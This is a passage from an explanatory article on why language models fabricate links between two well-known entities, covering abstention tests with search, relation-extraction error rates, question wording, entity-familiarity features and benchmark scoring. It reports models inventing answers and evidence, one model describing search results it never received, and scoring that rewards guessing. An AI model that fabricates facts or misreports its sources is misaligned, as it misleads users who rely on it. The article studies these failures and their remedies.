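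The models did worse on questions with an impossible middle step than on questions with an impossible last step. With search, they declined to answer and gave the right reason on 4 to 31% of the middle-step questions, compared with 20 to 55% of the last-step questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 91% of the middle-step questions as if nothing were wrong. The remaining steps may make the impossible one look reliable, because the question's wording seems to treat the connection as given and goes straight to the next step.

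Search lowered the rate of correct refusals in nine of the ten models. Claude Sonnet 5's rate, for example, fell from 39.6% to 26.8%. Depending on the model, search undid 20% to 67% of the refusals that had been correct without it, and corrected only 4% to 17% of the other responses.

With search, the share of fabricated answers fell in eight of the ten models, and in several it fell steeply. For GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, it dropped from 74.6% to 35.5%. But half of that model's runs used up all eight permitted searches and ended without any answer. The researchers recorded those runs as failures and did not ask for a final response. A commercial chatbot would normally have to show the user something at that point, and the test didn't measure what that would be.

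When the models declined with search, they gave the right reason 85 to 98% of the time, so their main difficulty was apparently deciding to stop. False premises were the easiest of the three causes, probably because a document can contradict them directly, whereas an unknown answer gives the model no comparable signal. An undocumented link is likely to resemble an unknown answer in this respect. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers built their questions from older collections of the same three types, and the broken step is not always a relation between two known entities.

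### What happens if search reports a miss

Of these experiments, the one by Chandradevan and colleagues comes closest to testing a link that no page states. They took 557 questions that can be answered from Wikipedia and ran each one twice on an index of 21 million passages. For the second run, they removed the articles with the answer and any other passage that contained it, so each question still had a true answer but nothing in the index stated it.

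The search tool returned its usual five passages whether or not the index contained the answer. When it didn't, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 abstained on an average of 24% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 65%. Across all the models, 65% of the wrong answers copied a phrase from one of the irrelevant passages. This supports the suspicion that top-k results not only fail to prevent fabrications but also supply material for them.

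The researchers then replaced the passages with a short message that the search had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. Abstention in the three models rose to 84%, and wrong answers fell to 11%. An empty list alone raised abstention to 79%, and a message that also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown" raised it to 93%. But when the tool returned the usual passages under a warning that they might be irrelevant, abstention reached only 29%, evidently because the models kept using the passages.

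Other models hardly responded to the message. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, abstained less than 1% of the time. In most of its wrong answers, its reasoning described search results that it had never received. Its training had rewarded only correct answers, which *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes as the main way to train search agents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also continued to answer, abstaining on about 3% of the questions after the message. With no supporting passage, they relied on what they had retained from training and were right on 39% of the questions.

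That success would not carry over to undocumented links. The deleted facts came from Wikipedia, so the models had probably seen them in training. If no document has ever recorded a relation, a model that answers from memory can only guess. An instruction in the system prompt, the standing text a developer puts before the conversation, worked somewhat better for these two models but raised their abstention rate only to 17%.

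The experiment's search tool also had information that a real one lacks, because the researchers knew which answers they had deleted. When they tried to detect the misses automatically for the smaller Qwen3 model, a predictor based on BM25 scores caught 16% of them on one set of questions and 37% on the other. A language model that read the passages caught 61% and 71%, but it also rejected the results for 28% and 34% of the questions that the index could answer.

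## How separate facts about two names become one false link

When no retrieved passage states how two entities are related, the model still has passages about each one to write from. To connect them, it needs a verb such as "designed for" or "owned". It can pick up a wrong one from a passage about someone else with the same name, from two names that appear side by side, from a chain of true facts, or from the question itself. Associations from the model's training can reinforce any of these errors.

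### Four routes to a false link

Two entities may share a name. Suppose Brimstad once had an electrician also named Lena Orvick, and a local newspaper wrote about her. A model that treats the two women as one person will write that the glassware designer worked for Brimstad, and it will have a real article to cite. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) tested this in *AmbigDocs*, using Wikipedia documents about different entities with the same name. One question was where Michael Jordan received his education, and the documents described several Michael Jordans. The models of the time often gave an ambiguous answer or merged facts about different people.

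A false merge can also attach a true relation to the wrong person. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a system that collects triples from a language model and merges duplicate entities. One triple listed Eleonora Gonzaga as an influence on her son Guidobaldo II della Rovere, Duke of Urbino. Another Eleonora Gonzaga married Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622. The two women's names were identical, whereas the names in the Munich case were only similar. The system merged the women and so linked the duke to an empress who lived a century later.

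A model may also infer a false link from names that appear side by side. The trade-fair programme lists Orvick and Brimstad in the same hall, and a model may turn that into a collaboration. The inference has some basis, because writers usually have a reason to mention two names together, but that reason may be only alphabetical order. Some search software also links names on this basis. Rajesh, Holur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Panini* that HippoRAG, a system that searches a network of entities, links names that occur together in a text whether or not they are related.

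A model can also build a chain from facts that are true individually:

(Lena Orvick, designed for, Halden Glassworks)

(Halden Glassworks, supplied, Brimstad Lamps)

It doesn't follow that Orvick designed anything for Brimstad. Some relations, such as ancestry, are transitive. If A is an ancestor of B and B is an ancestor of C, then A is an ancestor of C. Different relations can also combine validly. For example, someone born in Turin was born in Italy, because Turin is in Italy. Many ordinary questions require such chains, so a model has to distinguish valid chains from invalid ones rather than avoid them all.

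*Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation researchers, includes a real error of roughly this kind. Two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, each judged whether the two author names in each of 372 pairs belonged to the same person. The names in each pair had the same surname, the same first initial and at least two co-authors in common. Both models were highly confident that the names in seven pairs belonged to the same person, but they were wrong about one pair, Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim. The two had worked with the same people, apparently in the same laboratory. The shared surname probably contributed too, so this error combines two of the routes.

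Finally, the question may already assume the link. If a user asks "Which lamps did Orvick design for Brimstad?", the model only has to name a lamp, and the history of Brimstad will mention several. The answer may look well sourced because the lamp exists and the cited page describes it.

### What models do with unrelated pairs

Relation extraction, a long-standing task, tests for this error directly. A model gets a sentence and two entities in it, and chooses the relation between them from a fixed list. The list often includes "no relation", so researchers can measure how often a model wrongly chooses a relation when the text contains both entities but no relation between them.

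Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement*. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, sentences from SciERC, a collection of computer science abstracts in which people had labelled the relations. Of 1,475 pairs with the label "no relation", the model gave 1,430 some relation, or 96.9%. The researchers call this share the hallucination rate:

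hallucination rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall

TP is the number of unrelated pairs that the model correctly labelled "no relation" (here 45), and FN is the number that it labelled as related (here 1,430). Recall is the share of a class that a model finds, so the hallucination rate is one minus recall on the "no relation" class. The 96.9% rate applies only to unrelated pairs, not to all the model's answers.

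The test set also contained 980 related pairs. The model answered "no relation" for only 45 of the 2,455 pairs, and all 45 were unrelated. Its errors seem to come more from rarely using this option than from poor judgement about individual sentences. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it instructed the model to determine which relationship could be inferred, and only then to answer "no relation" if none existed.

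Changes to the prompt and the training made a large difference:

| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | Unrelated pairs given a relation, SciERC | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 96.9% | 80.7% |
| Definitions, guidelines and ten examples | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| Training on correct answers | 56.8% | 42.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 31.4% | 23.1% |
| DEPTH, the researchers' method | 12.6% | 7.9% |

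DEPTH first shortens the sentence. A grammar program maps which words depend on which others and finds the shortest path between the two entities, such as "methodology → improve → accuracy". The model then rewrites the sentence around that path, which removes names and clauses unrelated to the pair. It next chooses a relation for each pair, then checks all the choices for the sentence together for omissions and contradictions.

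DEPTH also changes the reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers. That model receives the shortened sentence and the chosen label but not the explanation, so a persuasive explanation can't raise the score. Removing this change raised the rate on SciERC the most, from 12.6% to 31.4%, compared with 21.9% without the grammar step and 15.1% without the final review.

The drawback of this improvement was that DEPTH wrongly labelled about 340 related pairs as unrelated, so its "no relation" answers were right 79.1% of the time. Its overall accuracy was still far better than the original model's. Using a larger model alone helped little. With the short instruction, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 still assigned a relation to 86.9% of the unrelated pairs.

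### Why other tests give much lower rates

The 96.9% figure comes from one model, one prompt and a difficult dataset. On TACRED, a collection of news and web text, the same model and prompt gave 55.6%. TACRED is known for labelling errors, but a corrected version gave 55.7%.

Aguda, Wilson and colleagues (2025), researchers at JPMorgan Chase, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models*. They too used pairs that annotators had labelled as unrelated. GPT-4 invented a relation for less than 0.1% of the pairs from company filings and for 14 to 15% of those from TACRED. They had asked it to reason step by step, which may have reduced its errors. Their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Yang and colleagues, because they counted only relations that were incorrect or that the text didn't support, whereas Yang and colleagues counted every answer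 other than "no relation".

Aguda and colleagues were more concerned that models output "no relation" too readily. In one example, the model's reasoning suggested that one party was an owner or shareholder of the other, but neither relation was on the list, so the model output "no relation". The label therefore often means only that no listed relation applies. Some errors in these tests may be loose descriptions of a real connection rather than pure inventions.

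An example from Yang and colleagues is similarly debatable. A sentence describes applying a method to one language-processing task "instead of" another, and the model labels the relation between the two tasks "compare". The supposedly correct answer was "no relation", but the dataset's definition of "compare" includes listing two opposing entities.

Which error is more common also depends on the model. In *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026), the older models LLaMA2 and GLM2 missed real relations in academic articles more often than they invented false ones, while T5 did the reverse.

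The task is still hard for newer models that have not been trained for it. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the list of relations for each dataset but no examples. On TACRED, where nearly four fifths of the pairs are unrelated, the models' F1 scores were 0.53 and 0.45, respectively. F1 combines the share of asserted relations that are correct with the share of real relations that the model finds. On CoNLL04, which has only related pairs, both models scored above 0.9.

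Unrelated pairs may explain part of that gap, but TACRED also has 41 relations, compared with five in CoNLL04. F1 also falls when a model misses or mislabels a relation, so these scores can't be used to tell how often the models invented one. Both models ran at their default settings, so GPT-5.4 did no reasoning before answering. A three-billion-parameter Llama model trained for the task reached 0.69 on TACRED, so size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle there either.

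### Questions with a missing paragraph

Relation extraction usually involves a single sentence, whereas a chatbot merges several passages. MuSiQue, which Trivedi and colleagues published in 2022, is closer to the chatbot's task. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) describes each MuSiQue item as a complex question, the simpler questions it breaks down into, and a set of candidate paragraphs.

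A question in this style would be "When was the company founded for which Lena Orvick designed lamps?" Answering it takes two steps:

1. For which company did Orvick design lamps?
2. When was that company founded?

MuSiQue makes such a question unanswerable by removing the paragraph that supports one of the steps. Without the paragraph for the first step, the model might still have a profile of Orvick and a history of Brimstad that includes its founding year. Both entities would be well documented, and only the link would be missing. The model could still answer "1921" by assuming the link without stating it.

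This resembles an undocumented link, except that the removed fact is true and the model may have seen it in training. The correct answer can also remain in the text after the fact is removed. *SELD* (2026), which uses 2,417 MuSiQue questions in both answerable and unanswerable form, counts the supposedly unanswerable cases where this happens. A model that guesses the missing step can then give the correct answer, but in a test of abstention this still counts as an error.

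In a related 2026 test, Rajesh and colleagues checked a set of ordinary MuSiQue questions against the source documents, first with language models and then by hand, and found 766 answerable and 153 unanswerable. Most of the 153 were unanswerable because the evidence was missing or insufficient, the question was ambiguous, or the original annotation was wrong, not because anyone had deliberately broken them. GPT-4o-mini answered all the questions with different search methods and was always told to reply "N/A" if the evidence was insufficient.

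| Search method | Score on answerable questions | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 35.0 | 78.4% |
| Embedding search | 53.3 | 63.4% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 63.6 | 50.3% |
| Panini, the researchers' system | 75.0 | 72.6% |

The score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Among the first three methods, the model gave more correct answers but refused less often when search was better. This is probably because better search finds more of the evidence, and nearly complete evidence is easier to mistake for complete evidence. With keyword search, the model may have refused often mostly because the results were poor, since its low score on answerable questions suggests that it often lacked the evidence for those too.

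Panini largely avoided this trade-off. It converts each document into short question-and-answer pairs, such as "When was Barack Obama born?" and the date, and gives the model only those that match the steps of the user's question. Each pair contains one explicit relation, so the model has fewer stray names to connect. Panini also searches differently, so the format may not fully explain the result. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model, though newer ones, too, had trouble with the unanswerable multi-step questions discussed earlier.

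Even when a question is answerable, the model often doesn't receive the evidence for every step. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) examined 6,404 steps from MuSiQue questions, using a language model as the judge, and found that the retrieved passages could answer only 49.1% of them. The share fell from 68.5% for first steps to 18.5% for fourth steps, because a system can't search for an entity before an earlier step has identified it. In about half of the failures, the right paragraph was not retrieved. In the rest, it was retrieved, but the judge did not find the necessary fact in the text.

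### Does the wording of the question matter?

Asking "How is Orvick connected to Brimstad?" instead of "Is Orvick connected to Brimstad?" assumes that a connection exists. No published test appears to compare these two wordings for links that no source states, but there is good evidence about false claims in general.

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into requests with five levels of presupposition. For the claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile, the requests ranged from asking whether this was so to demanding a report confirming it. The models answered without search, and another language model judged whether each answer agreed with the claim. The table shows how often two reasoning models responded correctly, by rejecting false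 claims and agreeing with true ones.

| Request | Gemini 2.5 Pro, false claims | Gemini 2.5 Pro, true claims | GPT-5 Mini, false claims | GPT-5 Mini, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the claim is true | 84.0% | 80.3% | 79.2% | 68.6% |
| Mentions having heard it | 79.2% | 84.0% | 71.1% | 76.9% |
| Treats it as established and asks for evidence | 76.4% | 86.1% | 66.7% | 78.2% |
| Asks for an article confirming it | 70.3% | 88.9% | 61.4% | 71.8% |
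| Demands a report confirming it | 58.8% | 91.4% | 63.3% | 75.0% |

With Gemini, stronger wording raised agreement with both true and false claims. The wording apparently made the model more likely to agree regardless of what information it had about the claim. This helps when the claim is true, but it only adds risk when the claim is an undocumented link, because the sources support neither a yes nor any details. A plain "how" question assumes the link without insisting on it, so it probably falls near the second or third row of the table. A request to write a profile of Orvick's work for Brimstad would be riskier.

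The researchers also read 240 responses in which two open-weight models supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning before giving the wrong answer. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report.

A yes-or-no question can bias the answer too. In *ERBench*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked models whether a film with a particular year, actor and director existed, and then asked about the same facts in negated form. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 15% of the plain questions and 94% of the negated ones, while Llama 2 was wrong on 95% and 0%. Evidently GPT-3.5 tended to answer yes and Llama 2 no. GPT-4's error rates were much closer together, at 35% and 47%, and current models may be more balanced. But a correct "no" about Orvick and Brimstad could still reflect a tendency to answer no, so a good test would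 also include pairs with a documented link.

One remedy is to have the model check the question's premise before answering. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tried this on 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of them with a false premise. The models answered both kinds equally fluently. When asked directly whether the premise was sound, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave average scores of 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for flawed ones, which makes the two kinds hard to tell apart.

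A weak check for false premises can also do harm. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) argues that most tests contain far more false premises than real conversations do, and so hide the harm a check does by objecting to sound questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a false premise, and a check catches 80% of them but also objects to 10% of the other questions. It would catch 40 false premises and raise 95 mistaken objections.

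## How recognising a name suppresses "I don't know" inside the model

Developers train chatbots to decline questions they can't answer, but models often answer even when no passage connects the two names in the question. Research on their internal workings suggests one reason, which is that a model is less likely to decline when it recognises a name from training, even if it hasn't retained the fact the user wants.

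### Features, sparse autoencoders and steering

Each layer of a language model represents every token in a text as a vector, a long list of numbers like those used in embedding search. A feature is a pattern in these vectors that corresponds to something a person can describe, such as the name of a sport or a mention of uncertainty. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction, and the further a vector extends in that direction, the more active the feature is.

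The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A model represents more concepts than the vector has numbers, so the patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that separates them. It converts each vector x into thousands of activations, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs x from the few that remain:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is the direction of one feature, each a is that feature's activation, and b is a constant vector. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the number of active features. The second penalty makes the network represent each vector with few features, which often have a recognisable meaning. People name a feature by reading the texts in which it is active, so a label such as "unknown entity" is an interpretation.

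To test whether a feature affects what a model writes, researchers can steer the model. While it runs, they add a multiple of the feature's direction to the vector:

new x = x + αd

A large α makes the feature far more active than the text alone would. If the answers change as expected, the feature can influence them.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that track familiarity in Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. They had the models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. They then searched for features that were active on the last token of known names but not of unknown ones, or the reverse.

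The study found some features that were active on known entities and others that were active on unknown ones, and the best of them worked for all four types of entity. In the smaller model, with two billion parameters, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the made-up names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The researchers then asked the chat version of that model 100 questions about unknown entities. It declined some of them without steering, and nearly all of them when the researchers steered it by adding the unknown-entity direction. With the direction added, it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. When the researchers removed this direction from the model's weights, it refused much less often.

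Adding the known-entity direction had less effect, lowering the refusal rate only slightly. In one example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but the steered model made up facts about him. A larger Gemma 2 model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

Steering also changed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another. Some parts of the model normally move facts about an entity from its name to the place where the answer begins. When the researchers added the unknown-entity direction, these parts attended less to the name, even if the entity was known.

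### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they approximated parts of the model with 30 million features and traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others. They estimate that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

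In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the sport played by Michael Batkin, whose name it did not recognise. When they gave it the start of a sentence to complete, outside the usual chat format, it wrote that he played pickleball. In the chat format, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him.

The tracing showed a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever the text is formatted as a conversation with an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. When the question is about Michael Jordan instead, features for known entities and known answers inhibit both groups, and the model answers "Basketball". The researchers also induced the error by activating the known-answer features in the Batkin question, which made the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

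The most relevant example is a natural error. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that other people wrote. As a triple, its claim was:

(Andrej Karpathy, wrote, ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks)

Both entities are well documented, but the link between them is false. When the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, the model responded that it couldn't confidently name a paper. Several known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When they inhibited these features strongly, the model eventually declined to answer about Karpathy too.

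Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary, says that such misfires can occur when Claude recognises a name but doesn't know anything else about the person. The Karpathy case suggests that they can also occur when a model has retained a good deal about someone but lacks the particular fact. The model had retained that Karpathy works on deep learning, which probably helped it choose a plausible paper.

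The case differs from an undocumented link in that a search would have found negative evidence, since the paper lists its authors. For Orvick and Brimstad, there may be no page with such evidence.

### How much these features explain

Both studies had to activate the features very strongly. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the model's own activation vector. Lindsey and colleagues needed activations well above those on the original prompts, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. A feature that changes behaviour when activated this strongly may have little effect at its normal levels.

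Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this for the Gemma features. They paired a question about an unknown entity with a similar question about a known one, copied the feature's value from the first into the second, and measured how much abstention rose:

share transferred = (abstention after copying − abstention before) / (natural difference in abstention)

A share of 1 would mean that the feature's normal value reproduces the whole difference between known and unknown names. Che and Li confirmed that the features distinguish known from unknown names and that extreme steering with the unknown-entity feature makes the model abstain. But copying normal values transferred only a small fraction of the difference. The same type of test detected an effect for a direction that controls another kind of refusal, so the method can detect one.

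Che and Li also tried a broader direction, the average difference between the vectors for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value strongly affected abstention, while removing it had a weak effect. The reverse was true in Gemma. The models therefore seem to use information about familiarity, but no single feature turns abstention on or off by itself. Che and Li did not test the Claude mechanism, in which many features act together.

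Besides familiarity, the role a model is told to play can affect whether it declines to answer. In a later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku to act as a preschool pupil and asked for the square root of 27. It answered "I don't know!" and suggested playing with blocks. When they told it to act as a graduate student, it gave the correct answer.

Tests of behaviour alone support a general link between recognising a name and answering instead of refusing. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested a panel of models on named people and projects, and found that they refused often for little-known names and almost never for universally known ones. Some models never refused and always wrote a confident biography, even if it was about the wrong person.

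*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) asked Gemma-4-12B, a newer Google model, about three groups of 42 athletes, five times each. The model refused every time for 28 of the real but obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the known ones. The similar results for obscure and invented athletes suggest that it was responding to familiarity, not to whether the person exists. The Polish Bielik models in the same study almost never refused, although their internal activity also distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones. A model can evidently represent this difference and still answer, and how the difference affects its response probably depends on its training.

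### Why two familiar names are the worst case

Suppose a user asks, "Which lamps did Lena Orvick design for Brimstad Lamps?", and the model's training text contained plenty about both. Each name should activate known-entity features and weaken the tendency to decline. These features respond to the entity, and nothing in the published experiments suggests that they become less active when the relation between two entities is missing. If Orvick were unknown, the features for unfamiliar names would favour declining, but that safeguard is absent when both names are familiar. This is an inference from experiments with one name at a time, since no published study appears to have measured these features on a question about two entities.

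A model could still have a signal that reflects the question as a whole. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in the vectors just after the end of a question. In an early Gemma chat model, they found a feature that distinguished questions the model was about to answer correctly from those it was about to get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73 (0.5 is chance). This is useful but would miss many errors. The feature is also active on texts about undisclosed or undetermined matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

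Such signals may be least reliable for familiar names. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 questions based on Wikidata triples. They measured how much each wrong answer depended on the subject of the question by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and recording how far the probabilities of its possible answers shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination. An example would be the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, since the two names often occur together.

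(The paper contains a similar mistake. It gives "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as its example of a correct answer, but Obama taught in Chicago and studied elsewhere.)

The table shows Llama's answers by the popularity of the subject, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia page views.

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Wrong, associated with the subject | Wrong, not associated |
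|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors in the lowest group and 29% in the highest. They were much harder to detect. Methods that read the model's internal state or confidence separated them from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. When the researchers trained the model to refuse one kind of error while still giving its correct answers, it learned to refuse 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones.

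Cheang and colleagues suggest that the model's internal state mainly reflects whether it is recalling something about the subject, which it does in both correct answers and associated errors. Part of the similarity follows from their definition, because they selected associated errors for their dependence on the name. But the model's vectors for the subjects also had nearly the same length in both cases, which the definition did not require.

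The model was right far more often about popular subjects, which qualifies the "worst case" claim. That advantage disappears when no document states the link between two names, because the model could not have learned the correct answer in training. It still has strong associations with both names, and an error based on them looks like genuine recall.

### Where the invented content comes from

A model that starts to answer has to produce something specific, and the type of relation affects how easily it can. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, studied what they call linear relations. In a linear relation, one simple rule approximately converts the model's vector for any subject into its vector for the right object:

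o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the subject's vector and o is the object's vector. The matrix W and the constant b are the same for every subject. The relation between a landmark and its country fits this rule well. The relation between a person and their father fits less well, presumably because a model has to memorise each person's father separately. To score linearity, the researchers fitted the rule to some known pairs, then measured how much closer it brought the subject's vector to the correct object's vector on other pairs.

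The rule also gives an answer for a landmark that doesn't exist, so Lu and colleagues expected models to fabricate more often for linear relations. They tested this with SyntHal, a set of 3,000 questions about invented subjects, 200 for each of 15 relations, and counted any specific answer as a hallucination. When asked which country "Tedoso Hall" is in, a model answered the United States. That relation had a linearity score of 0.94. Models also fabricated answers for relations with low scores. The relation between a company and its chief executive scored 0.62, and a model named an invented person, "Golan Vekstein", as head of "Dalete Systems".

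Across the 15 relations, hallucination rates tended to rise with linearity in all four main models, which had seven or eight billion parameters (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). The pattern also held in two larger Mistral models, with correlations of 0.90 at 24 billion parameters and 0.58 at 123 billion. But each correlation is based on only 15 points, and Lu and colleagues stress that they have not shown that linearity causes the errors. Relations also differ in how many plausible answers they have, which may explain part of the effect.

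The second test used real subjects and measured whether a wrong answer was at least of the right type, which it more often was for linear relations. One model named Nike as the developer of the iISO flash shoe, a camera fitting, presumably because of the word "shoe". That claim connects two real things. Another answer gave the violinist Yehudi Menuhin a father called "Salomon Menuhin", who did not exist, so a reader who looked up the name would find nobody. Among the questions the models did answer, accuracy was also higher for linear relations, so a linear structure may help when a model has retained the fact and cause harm when it hasn't.

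A model could easily name an existing manufacturer for one of Orvick's lamps if "which company made this lamp?" behaves like the relation between a product and its maker, which scored 0.92. Nobody seems to have measured the linearity of relations such as "designed for".

The wrong answer may also be whatever the model associates most strongly with the subject. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, examined errors by Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J on questions with one correct answer. In these models, earlier layers collect attributes of the subject, and later layers select the one that fits the relation in the question. In 78% of Llama-2's errors, 70% of Pythia's and 33% of GPT-J's, the right answer was among the collected attributes, but the later layers selected something else.

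In these errors, the average strength of association with the subject was 1.69 for the wrong answer and 1.17 for the right one. In effect, the model gave the strongest association regardless of the relation. In the remaining errors, the wrong answer also had the stronger association, at 0.81 against 0.47, but the model had collected little about the subject. If a link is undocumented, the first step would supply many attributes of Orvick but none that answers the question, so the second step could only select a wrong one or guess. For example, the model might turn the fact that Orvick designed for Halden Glassworks into an answer about lamps.

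A high probability does not guarantee that an answer is correct, either. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) presents selected cases, from eight fields, where models gave a wrong answer a probability of at least 97%. Some were about familiar topics, such as Waterloo and the 1968 Nobel Prizes.

The relation itself can be an invention. Lo, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *On Exploring the Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, had OpenAI models connect pairs of entities from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. One output connected two film stars with a marriage that never took place:

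(Kate Winslet, spouse, Jamie Foxx)

Marriage is a common relation between two actors, and both names are famous, so the triple looks plausible. The prompts may have contributed, because they required the models to insert a relation between two entities and had no option to answer that there was none.

### What changes with retrieved passages

Almost all of this research used models without search, so it is unclear how much of it applies to a search-augmented chatbot. Some direct evidence comes from a second test by Lo and colleagues, who gave models a paragraph that mentioned both entities and asked what relation it described. The models often answered with a more common relation instead. When a paragraph said that Tom Hanks had co-founded the production company Playtone, ChatGPT answered that he owned it. DBpedia lists both relations, so the answer was true but did not come from the paragraph.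 Associations from training can therefore override a passage, at least in models from 2023. Newer models may follow the passage more closely. The test paragraphs also stated a relation, whereas a passage retrieved for an undocumented link would not.

Retrieved passages might also make a model less likely to decline, as familiar names do, because several pages about an obscure person could make the name look familiar. That would fit Chandradevan and colleagues' finding that three models abstained far more often when the search tool returned an empty list than when it returned irrelevant passages. It would not explain why Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 kept answering without any passages, though they may have done so because they recognised the names in the questions. Both explanations are conjecture, because the experiment recorded only answers. A model may also decline less when it has passages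 because they contain phrases it can copy.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* proposes measuring familiarity before the model answers, which takes almost no compute, and sending unfamiliar questions to a search or declining them. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that such a filter would withhold more answers about obscure entities. The filter would also let the question about Orvick and Brimstad through, because both names are familiar even though no relation between them is documented.

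## How scoring and training reward a guess, and how they can reward abstention

A chatbot's training partly determines whether it declines a question, and developers judge that training largely by test scores. On most tests, a guess can earn a point but "I don't know" earns nothing.

### Why guessing survives training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, analysed this incentive in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. They show that generating only true statements is at least as hard as sorting true statements from false ones. Birthdays and other arbitrary facts follow no pattern that would help with the sorting. In a simplified setting, a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays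 appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An undocumented link gives the model even less to learn from, because it doesn't appear in the training text at all.

Later training is supposed to remove such errors, but the usual scoring rewards guessing. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none. If a model's answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is c for answering and 0 for abstaining, so guessing scores higher on average whenever c is above zero. This is still true when a model can search but finds nothing.

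Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked grade answers this way and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate chat responses from 1 to 10, but under its instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains some made-up information.

Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then:

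c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if c is greater than t, so answering raises the model's expected score only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have discouraged guessing in the same way.

Suppose a test asks which lamp maker Lena Orvick designed for. The test's author knows the answer from a paper order book, but no page in the corpus states it. The model's best guess is Brimstad, with 30% confidence. Ordinary marking gives the guess an expected score of 0.3 points, compared with 0 for abstaining. With t at 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so the guess's expected score is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Even with t at 0.5, where the penalty is 1 point, the expected score is −0.4.

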